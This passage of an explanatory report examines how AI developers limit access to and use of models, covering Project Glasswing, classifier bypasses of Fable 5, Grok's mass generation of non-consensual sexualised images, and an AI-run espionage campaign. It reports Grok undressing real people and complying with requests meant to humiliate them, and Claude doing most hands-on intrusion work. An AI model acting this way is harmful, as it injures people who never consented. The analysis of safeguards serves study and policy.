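Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A method of answering meets the definition if, for every possible set of answers S and every single patient,

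P(S with the patient's record) ≤ e^ε × P(S without it)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When it is small, the answers look nearly the same whether or not the patient is in the database, so they reveal little about that patient.

The composition rule then says that privacy losses add up at worst. If the hospital answers n queries with losses ε₁ to εₙ, then

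total privacy loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The hospital can set a total budget, subtract each query's loss from it and stop answering when nothing is left. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per query, it can answer ten queries. Someone who starts with even odds on whether a patient's record is in the database can then reach odds of at most about 2.7 to 1 (e to 1), a probability of 73%. After 100 queries the bound would be about 22,000 to 1, which is practically no protection.

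All four conditions for a ceiling hold here. The noise limits the privacy loss from each answer, and the composition rule guarantees that the total loss can't exceed the sum of those limits. The hospital deducts every query from one budget for the whole database, so a researcher gains nothing by opening 50 accounts. Stopping the queries also stops the loss, because no later analysis of the answers can increase it. But the noise makes the answers less accurate. For a simple count with a loss of 0.1, the noise is typically about ten patients in either direction, which is tolerable in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of six useless.

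Differential privacy's guarantee applies only to what the answers reveal about an individual record. It is designed to let general patterns through, so researchers can learn that smoking causes cancer without learning whether a particular patient smokes. A model's ability to write software is also a general pattern, learned from so many examples that removing any one of them would hardly change it. If a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the protection for each person's data holds for any number of queries, but a rival could still distil the model's coding ability.

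The developer could hide the ability itself only by adding so much noise that the answers no longer showed it, and customers pay for answers that do. All customers would also have to share one budget, since any of them could sell their transcripts. A budget small enough to prevent copying would run out almost at once, and then nobody could use the model.

A query budget can strictly limit exact copying of a model's weights. A text answer of 1,000 tokens, each one of about 100,000 possible tokens, carries at most 1,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16,600 bits, or about 2 kilobytes. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills 2 terabytes. If the file can't be compressed, extracting it would take about a billion such answers, whatever the questions. If each answer were that long, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would carry less than a sixth of the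 file. But distillation doesn't require the file, and the 52,000 examples that were enough for Alpaca carry at most 110 megabytes by the same measure.

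## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Besides using rate limits to control how much each customer can use a model, a developer can limit who becomes a customer. The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations, for defensive use.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability comes from its skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the first software flaws it found. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model could also write exploits, which are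 programs that use a flaw to break in.

Defenders can use a list of such flaws to write patches, but attackers can use it to break into systems that haven't been patched yet. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to have the list first.

### Who got access

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own systems and open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

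Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At the output price, ignoring input costs, $100 million buys 800 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting, so the restriction was almost entirely on who could use the model, with little limit on how much they could use it.

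On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

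That estimate explains why these organisations needed the model, but it also shows why limiting access to 200 organisations can't cap the harm. One user who finds and exploits a serious flaw in such code could do enormous damage, and Mythos Preview has no restriction like Utah's list of acne creams to limit the harm from a single use.

### Unauthorised use from the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day it was announced. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It said it had found no evidence that the access affected its own core systems or went beyond that vendor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

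The outsiders were reportedly curious about unreleased models and did not use this one for cyberattacks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so the limit on users had been failing for two weeks by then.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The formula for a leak of LLaMA's weights applies here. Suppose 5,000 people can use the model and each has a one in 2,000 chance of letting an outsider in, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one does is 92%. With 50 people, it would be about 2.5%. Counting only partner organisations understates the risk, because each may have a hundred users or more.

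Lindner also thought that if a random online group could break in, China must already have done so. Lindner offered no direct evidence, but a well-funded intelligence service would presumably find it easier than hobbyists did.

This was still much less serious than the LLaMA leak. There is no sign that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route the group had used, which Meta could not do after LLaMA's weights leaked. But any flaw the group had already found would stay dangerous until somebody patched it, even if Anthropic closed the route.

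### The shutdown in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of US export controls in this way. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow problem.

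The episode is good evidence that a developer can stop the use of a model quickly if it has kept the weights, and evidence that stopping only some users is harder. The Australian sandbox can apply different limits to retail and wholesale clients because firms know which clients are which. Anthropic didn't know which of its users the order covered, so it had to cut off Americans as well.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

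Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was not alone in its view. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. If Anthropic and Stamos are right, the shutdown prevented very little harm, because anyone who wanted that kind of help could get it elsewhere. The value of limiting a model depends on how much more people can do with that model than with the ones they already have.

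On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days, although it had stronger safeguards. Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers the government had approved. It hoped to release the model more widely within weeks. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of government process should not become the norm.

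A presidential order earlier that month had set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies' participation was supposed to be voluntary, and officials had not finished the details. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding who got each new model with "No law. No process. No oversight". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

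The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

### Blocking one subject in a public model

Fable 5's safeguards are a domain limit. Anyone can use the model to write a novel or a spreadsheet formula, but smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. When they block a request, an older model answers it instead.

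Attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, such as help finding flaws in software, which defenders need to find before they can fix them. Anthropic therefore sorts requests by how dangerous they are and blocks some that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find that frustrating.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. That is a large improvement, but a block rate doesn't limit how many attempts succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts probably aren't independent, and 100 of them would be conspicuous. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's customer data for 30 days to investigate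 such patterns. It also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

The new classifier also blocks more ordinary coding and debugging. Still, most customers are clearly better off with a domain limit, which removes part of the model for everyone, than with a user limit, which denies outsiders the whole model. OpenAI has also limited the cyber abilities of a widely released model, GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic doubts that anyone can yet build safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so a domain limit lowers the expected harm but not the worst case.

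### How Anthropic widened access

On 21 August, Anthropic extended use of Mythos 5's results to more people without letting them interact with the model directly. Customers on its Enterprise plans could have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. Security companies would build it into their own products in a similar way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model.

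Restricting the output resembles Utah's drug list but works less well for software, because both attackers and the code's owner can use a description of a flaw. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own, so how well the restriction works depends largely on whether they do own it.

On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the conditions. The figures for blocked tasks come from a test of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 cyber tasks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes the test.

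| Level | Main uses | Approved users in each organisation | Tasks blocked out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | ordinary secure programming | no limit | 50 |
| Defense Access | responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | no default limit | 46 |
| Red Team Access | authorised attacks to test an organisation's security | 75 | 0 |
| Specialized Access | authorised tests of systems such as power grids | 25 | not given |

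With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. This middle level therefore imposed no domain limit on this test, so safety depends on choosing the right users and monitoring them. Applicants must show evidence such as professional certifications or a record of finding flaws, and confirm that they carry out background checks and use devices the organisation controls. Anthropic and the US government decide on Specialized Access together, and Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing partners to that level.

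Anthropic enforces the user limits automatically, at least for customers of its API. If an organisation goes over 75 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. Knight Capital's position limit had no such automatic effect.

The programme caps each organisation at 75 seats but has no published limit on the number of organisations. If Anthropic approves 100 organisations, 7,500 people could have Red Team Access. Seats are also a poor measure of use, since one person can run many AI agents at once. The cap probably helps most by making each organisation decide who needs access.

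The public got a restricted version of Mythos Preview's successor 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers could get scans from that successor 136 days after the announcement, and any security team that passed the checks could apply for direct access to a Mythos model 182 days after it.

European rules leave this kind of schedule mostly to developers. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists staged access as one of several possible safety measures. Its examples include restricting an API to vetted users and gradually admitting more as the developer learns how people use the model. The code doesn't set the number of users or the length of each stage.

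### How many flaws defenders fixed

The restriction was supposed to give defenders time, so the natural measure of success is how many flaws they fixed before attackers had a similar model. Most of the evidence outsiders can check concerns open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in this software, and Openwall (2026) preserves some of the figures from May.

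| | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. In the 164 days between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 flaws, or about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if nobody reported another, and each patch would protect only the people who installed it.

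Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reached a harsher conclusion about the same programme. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown: 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

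Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared two counts of fixed flaws. The dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which the maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

Garrity's most damaging claim is that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. The ledger's count of fixes did rise by only 15, from 202 to 217, but the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over the same period. The number of new fixes is probably closer to 208 than to 15. Garrity had noticed the mismatch between the two counts in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and suspected that nobody had reviewed the data carefully, which is a reasonable complaint about Anthropic's record-keeping.

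The choice of denominator matters even more. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported but only 1.7% of the possible flaws that its models found. The second figure makes maintainers look slower than they are, because nobody had told them about most of those findings. Anthropic attributes this backlog to a shortage of people who can check the findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real.

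This rate covers only about a sixth of the findings and, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

Results for curl, a data transfer program that Daniel Stenberg maintains, were much worse than the 94.2% figure would suggest. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine still needed assessment. Garrity also found that, where the ledger had severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

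False alarms take up time maintainers need for patches. Anthropic acknowledged in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project, which checks each finding and attaches proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 issues it reported. Cornelißen has a service to promote and the sample is small, but the result fits the view that careful checking is more useful than another thousand findings.

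VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders patched the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project, or that attackers had easier targets.

### What the partners found in their own software

Open-source software is only a small part of the programme. In October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from its open-source scanning between April and October. If both numbers are right, about 96% of the verified flaws were in software that the public dashboard doesn't cover. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

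Companies can usually patch their own code faster than volunteers can, so the published figures may understate how well the project worked. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. But Anthropic has given no total for the partners' fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that the company asks people to trust results whose details it won't release.

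Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But that reason doesn't apply to the total number of fixes, which Anthropic could presumably ask its partners for. Without that total, we can't know whether the head start mostly got flaws fixed or mostly produced a long list of flaws still to fix.

### The head start and the people without access

Restricting access can reduce harm even if defenders patch only the worst few hundred flaws in browsers and operating systems, because attackers who later get a similar model will find less to exploit. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Its researchers reported in late September that some similarly capable models had already arrived, so the head start lasted less than six months.

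A longer period of restricted access would have helped open-source maintainers only slightly. At about 100 patches a month, two extra months would have produced around 200 more. Doubling the rate from the start would have helped far more, but that takes money and people rather than secrecy. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since in August it announced another $35 million of credits for securing open-source software. But credits pay for AI, not maintainers' time, so they will help only as far as AI can do the checking and patching.

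Restricting access also means that most defenders don't have the best tools. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need these tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. A large bank can get through an application more easily than a small hospital, and Lindner worries that smaller companies will struggle most with AI-assisted attacks.

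Once an open-weight model is good enough, attackers can use it without anyone's approval. Defenders can use these models too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used a Chinese one while investigating an intrusion. An access limit therefore helps defenders most when the restricted model is far ahead of all others. As other models catch up, the limit does less to hold attackers back, but defenders outside the programme still can't use the restricted model.

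Most of the evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, although Schneier denies that it ever was. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks, and Mozilla's results also suggest a large advance. If Schneier is right, the restriction achieved little, although outsiders would not have lost much by it either.

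But defenders can do much of the work with ordinary models. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was not restricted to Glasswing partners, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning service. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The two groups are hardly comparable, because the companies had staff who could change the code immediately. A defender with a long list of known flaws would probably benefit more from such staff than from a better model for finding new ones.

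## Grok's image editing and outputs that spread beyond the user

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because its users might harm people who had never used the model. Users of Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this openly and in huge numbers. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X got Grok to undress women and children in real photos and post the results publicly. X and xAI belong to the same group of companies, so one owner controlled the model that made the images and the network that spread them.

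### Two weeks of image editing

The best source for the dates is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which draws on what both companies told the regulator. From spring 2025, any X user could reply to someone's photo and ask the @Grok account to alter it. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The companies learned on 28 December that users were making sexual images of real people and began to investigate.

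The surge came after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, reported that the @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Most of the people in Grok's images had not asked for them. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Only 6% of the images in a separate collection showed recognisable public figures, so most victims were probably ordinary users.

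### How many images

Estimates of the volume vary widely. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of people), examined what the @Grok account posted during 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Nolan (2026) puts the figure for five other leading sites at 79. The detection company Copyleaks estimated only about one image a minute, but according to Indicator, this was a conservative count of one stream of images on 31 December, when the surge had barely started.

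The best-known figure, 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The CCDH used an AI tool to label a random sample of 20,000 Grok images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, and the CCDH applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

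| Estimate | Period | Images examined | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | those the @Grok account posted | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 from 1–7 January | at least 1.8 million, women only | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | random sample of 20,000 | 3.0 million | 11,400 |

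The hourly rates are within a factor of two, which is good agreement given how differently the researchers defined the images. The CCDH's sample was large enough that random error would move its 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction, or about 30,000 images. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on only 101 sampled images, and random error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

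The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image affects its estimate more than its sampling does. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear and didn't look at the prompts. Its total therefore includes images of invented people and perhaps of some users who edited photos of themselves. Three million is a reasonable estimate of the sexualised images Grok posted, but nobody knows how many real people they showed without consent.

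### Which limit did the work

On 9 January, news outlets reported that Grok would make images on X only for paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the @Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The company appears to have tried limiting who could make images before limiting what the images could show.

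xAI gave the Canadian regulator a different order. On its account, both limits began on the public @Grok account on 8 January, and the content limit reached its other services on 14 January.

| Way of using Grok | Who can see the image | Subscribers only from | Sexualised images of real people blocked from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| @Grok account on X | anyone who can see the thread | 8 January | 8 January |
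| Grok chatbot inside X | people with the link | not given | 14 January |
| Grok app and website | people with the link | by June, for the Imagine tab | 14 January |

The paywall and the content limit started on the same day, so the fall in the number of images that followed can't show which one worked. But AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would reduce requests of every kind, and there is no obvious reason why paying users would want so many fewer bikini pictures. The drop in the share therefore suggests that the content limit worked.

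The limit worked less well elsewhere. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions. According to dev.ua, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, including 17 made after the reporters said they would use the images to humiliate the person. By xAI's dates, the block was coming into force everywhere during those days. AI Forensics also found that the app and website could still produce far more explicit images than the public account.

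Conger and colleagues found that even the public Grok account, which mostly ignored requests for bikinis after the change, still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X also blocked some images only for users in countries where those images are illegal, although the person in the photo may live elsewhere and viewers may be anywhere.

In March, X told the Canadian regulator that the measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half. The regulator objected that it was unclear what total had halved. The reduction is also surprisingly small compared with the AI Forensics result, which implies a fall of at least 80% on the public account, even before counting the drop in volume. X may have measured a longer period or a different set of images.

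### What a cap on volume could have done

A volume cap suits this kind of harm better than it suits hacking. One image usually hurts one person, so fewer images means less harm. Before the surge, the @Grok account posted about 35,000 images a day. If X had capped the account at that rate and 65% of the images had still been sexualised, it would have posted about 250,000 sexualised images during the 11 days of the CCDH study instead of 3 million. That would have spared many people, but 250,000 is still not a safe level.

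Grok's caps applied to each user. The image tools on X were initially free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). xAI's privacy assessment relied partly on a limit on queries from people who weren't logged in. xAI expected this to deter bad actors or push them to open accounts that it could ban, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed out that xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make such deepfakes at once.

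*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users. If each user were limited to a hypothetical ten images a day, together they could still produce 835 million a day, about 1,700 times what the public account produced during the surge. Users could therefore have caused the whole scandal without anyone reaching the limit.

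Bouchaud's collection suggests that many users each requested only a few images. About 8,500 users requested its 20,000 images, an average of 2.4 each. The true average must be higher because the collection was incomplete, but a limit of one image per user would still have allowed about 8,500 of these 20,000. As with the distillation campaigns, the problem was the number of people, and here most of them had no need to coordinate or hide.

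A total cap with an automatic stop would have dealt with this better, since X could see the surge as it happened. Instead, the companies started their crisis procedure on 28 December and took more than ten days to introduce the new technical limits. By the New York Times's conservative count, the surge added about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which may help explain the delay.

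### The user pays and someone else is hurt

In the Australian sandbox, the money that counts toward a client's A$10,000 cap is money that client could lose, so clients have a reason to be careful. Somebody who pays X for a subscription and uses Grok to undress a classmate in a photo loses nothing unless X or the police intervene, and the classmate may not even have an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them.

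X defended the paywall as an "extra layer of protection", and payment does make users easier to identify, which should deter some of them. But critics such as Engadget objected that the paywall turned the abuse into a premium feature. Knowing a subscriber's name also helps only after the image has been made.

The condition that each use counts against the right person was mostly met, because every request to the @Grok account came from a named X account. However, counting requests by account does not reveal how many images were made of each victim. A cap designed around victims would allow no sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent. xAI and X have no process for getting consent, and the Canadian regulator accepts that one may be impractical on a large social network. They use a content block instead, which relies on guesses based on the prompt and the photo.

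The number of images also leaves out how many people see each one. As a rough model, suppose an image does harm a to the victim simply by existing and a further b for every person who sees it. With N images and an average of v viewers,

total harm ≈ N × (a + b × v)

A volume cap limits N, the number of images, but not v, the number of people who view each one, because anyone who sees an image can save it and repost it. Suppose 1,000 images have 50 viewers each, or 50,000 views in all. If a popular account then reposts one of them to 2 million people, that image accounts for almost all the views. Halving N would halve the chance of such an image but would not reduce the harm it does to the person in it.

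Deleting the original doesn't undo this. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the first limits. Even where X had removed a post, the image remained available to anyone with its direct web address. X could remove the remaining posts and disable those addresses, but it can't delete copies on other sites or people's phones. Unlike a card theft, which a bank can refund in full, this harm can't be fully reversed.

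### Seven invented journalists

The link between queries and harm is even weaker for influence operations. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the invented journalists' names, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

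If each article took five queries (an invented but plausible number), the whole campaign needed about 500, which an ordinary paying API customer could send in a day. With a limit of ten queries a day, the work would have taken one account 50 days, or seven accounts about a week. A limit that low would make ChatGPT useless for most honest writers but would barely hinder a patient government.

The articles reached readers because editors accepted them. The same operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, where they needed no editor, but these seem to have drawn little attention. A Russian operation that OpenAI banned at the same time used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. It also ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know who they worked for. Some of the operation's claims spread far enough that officials denied them. One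 convincing document printed in a newspaper can have more effect than thousands of ignored comments, so the number of queries is almost useless for predicting the likely effect.

Editors could have stopped much of the Iranian campaign by checking that new contributors existed. The campaign went through only a dozen outlets, so it would have been much easier to block there than at the model.

### Limits on distribution

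This suggests capping distribution instead of generation. Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, has tried limiting distribution without reading people's messages. In 2019, it limited forwarding worldwide to five chats at a time. In April 2020, it lowered the limit to one chat for messages already forwarded through a chain of at least five steps. Later that month, WhatsApp reported that the number of these highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%.

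Repeated forwarding makes the second limit much stricter than the first. If every recipient forwards a message once to five new chats, the eighth round alone reaches 390,625 chats, whereas forwarding to one new chat each time reaches only eight chats over all eight rounds. Neither limit caps a message's total reach, because a chat may be a large group and people can forward the same message several times. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) simulated the earlier limits with data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits slowed messages considerably but did not stop the most viral ones.

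Delaying a false rumour is useful because fact-checkers can catch up and people may lose interest, but delay is less useful against an intimate image, which can hurt the victim as soon as a few classmates or colleagues see it. WhatsApp's 70% figure also counts messages of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much harmful material the limit stopped.

X had more options than WhatsApp because its sister company ran the model. It could have shown an edit of somebody else's photo only to the user who requested it, or held it until the photo's owner approved. Grok's other services already kept images private by default. Keeping edits private would have cut the audience sharply. However, private images can still leak, and the services that kept images private produced the most explicit ones.

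Platforms can also detect known illegal images by computing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each one and comparing new uploads with a list of these hashes. xAI already used such lists for child sexual abuse material. Matching can stop thousands of reposts of one picture, even on several platforms if they share the list. But a newly generated image isn't on any list, and a user with an image model can make another version in seconds. Hash matching therefore has to be combined with limits on generation to keep the number of new images manageable.

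The law increasingly requires both kinds of limit. British platforms must minimise how long illegal content stays up and remove it swiftly once they know about it. In September, Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December.

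Enforcement has been slow. Ofcom opened a case on 12 January and, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), had yet to reach even a provisional finding by mid-October. The European Commission announced its own case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and had not decided it by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok, although European law requires the largest platforms to look for such risks in advance.

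Canada went furthest. In June, its privacy commissioner found that both companies had broken the law by using people's photos this way without consent, and recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but promised annual outside audits and quarterly reports, and xAI described new filters and tighter limits on free users. The commissioner concluded that they had still not shown these measures worked. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

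A distribution limit also applies only on the platform that sets it. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum devoted to fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers whom Conger and colleagues cite. Such a site exists to spread this material, so its operators have no reason to limit sharing. The forum shut down in 2025, but the shutdown did not delete the videos visitors had saved.

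## Cyberattacks run from a few AI accounts

Most of Grok's users each did a little harm, and the total was large because there were so many of them. In hacking, one person with an AI model can attack dozens of organisations. A cap on users or queries limits total harm only if a small amount of use can't do great harm. AI companies' reports on the hackers they have caught are the best available test of this.

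### A suspected state campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

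In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could in theory supervise 24 to 30 such jobs at once.

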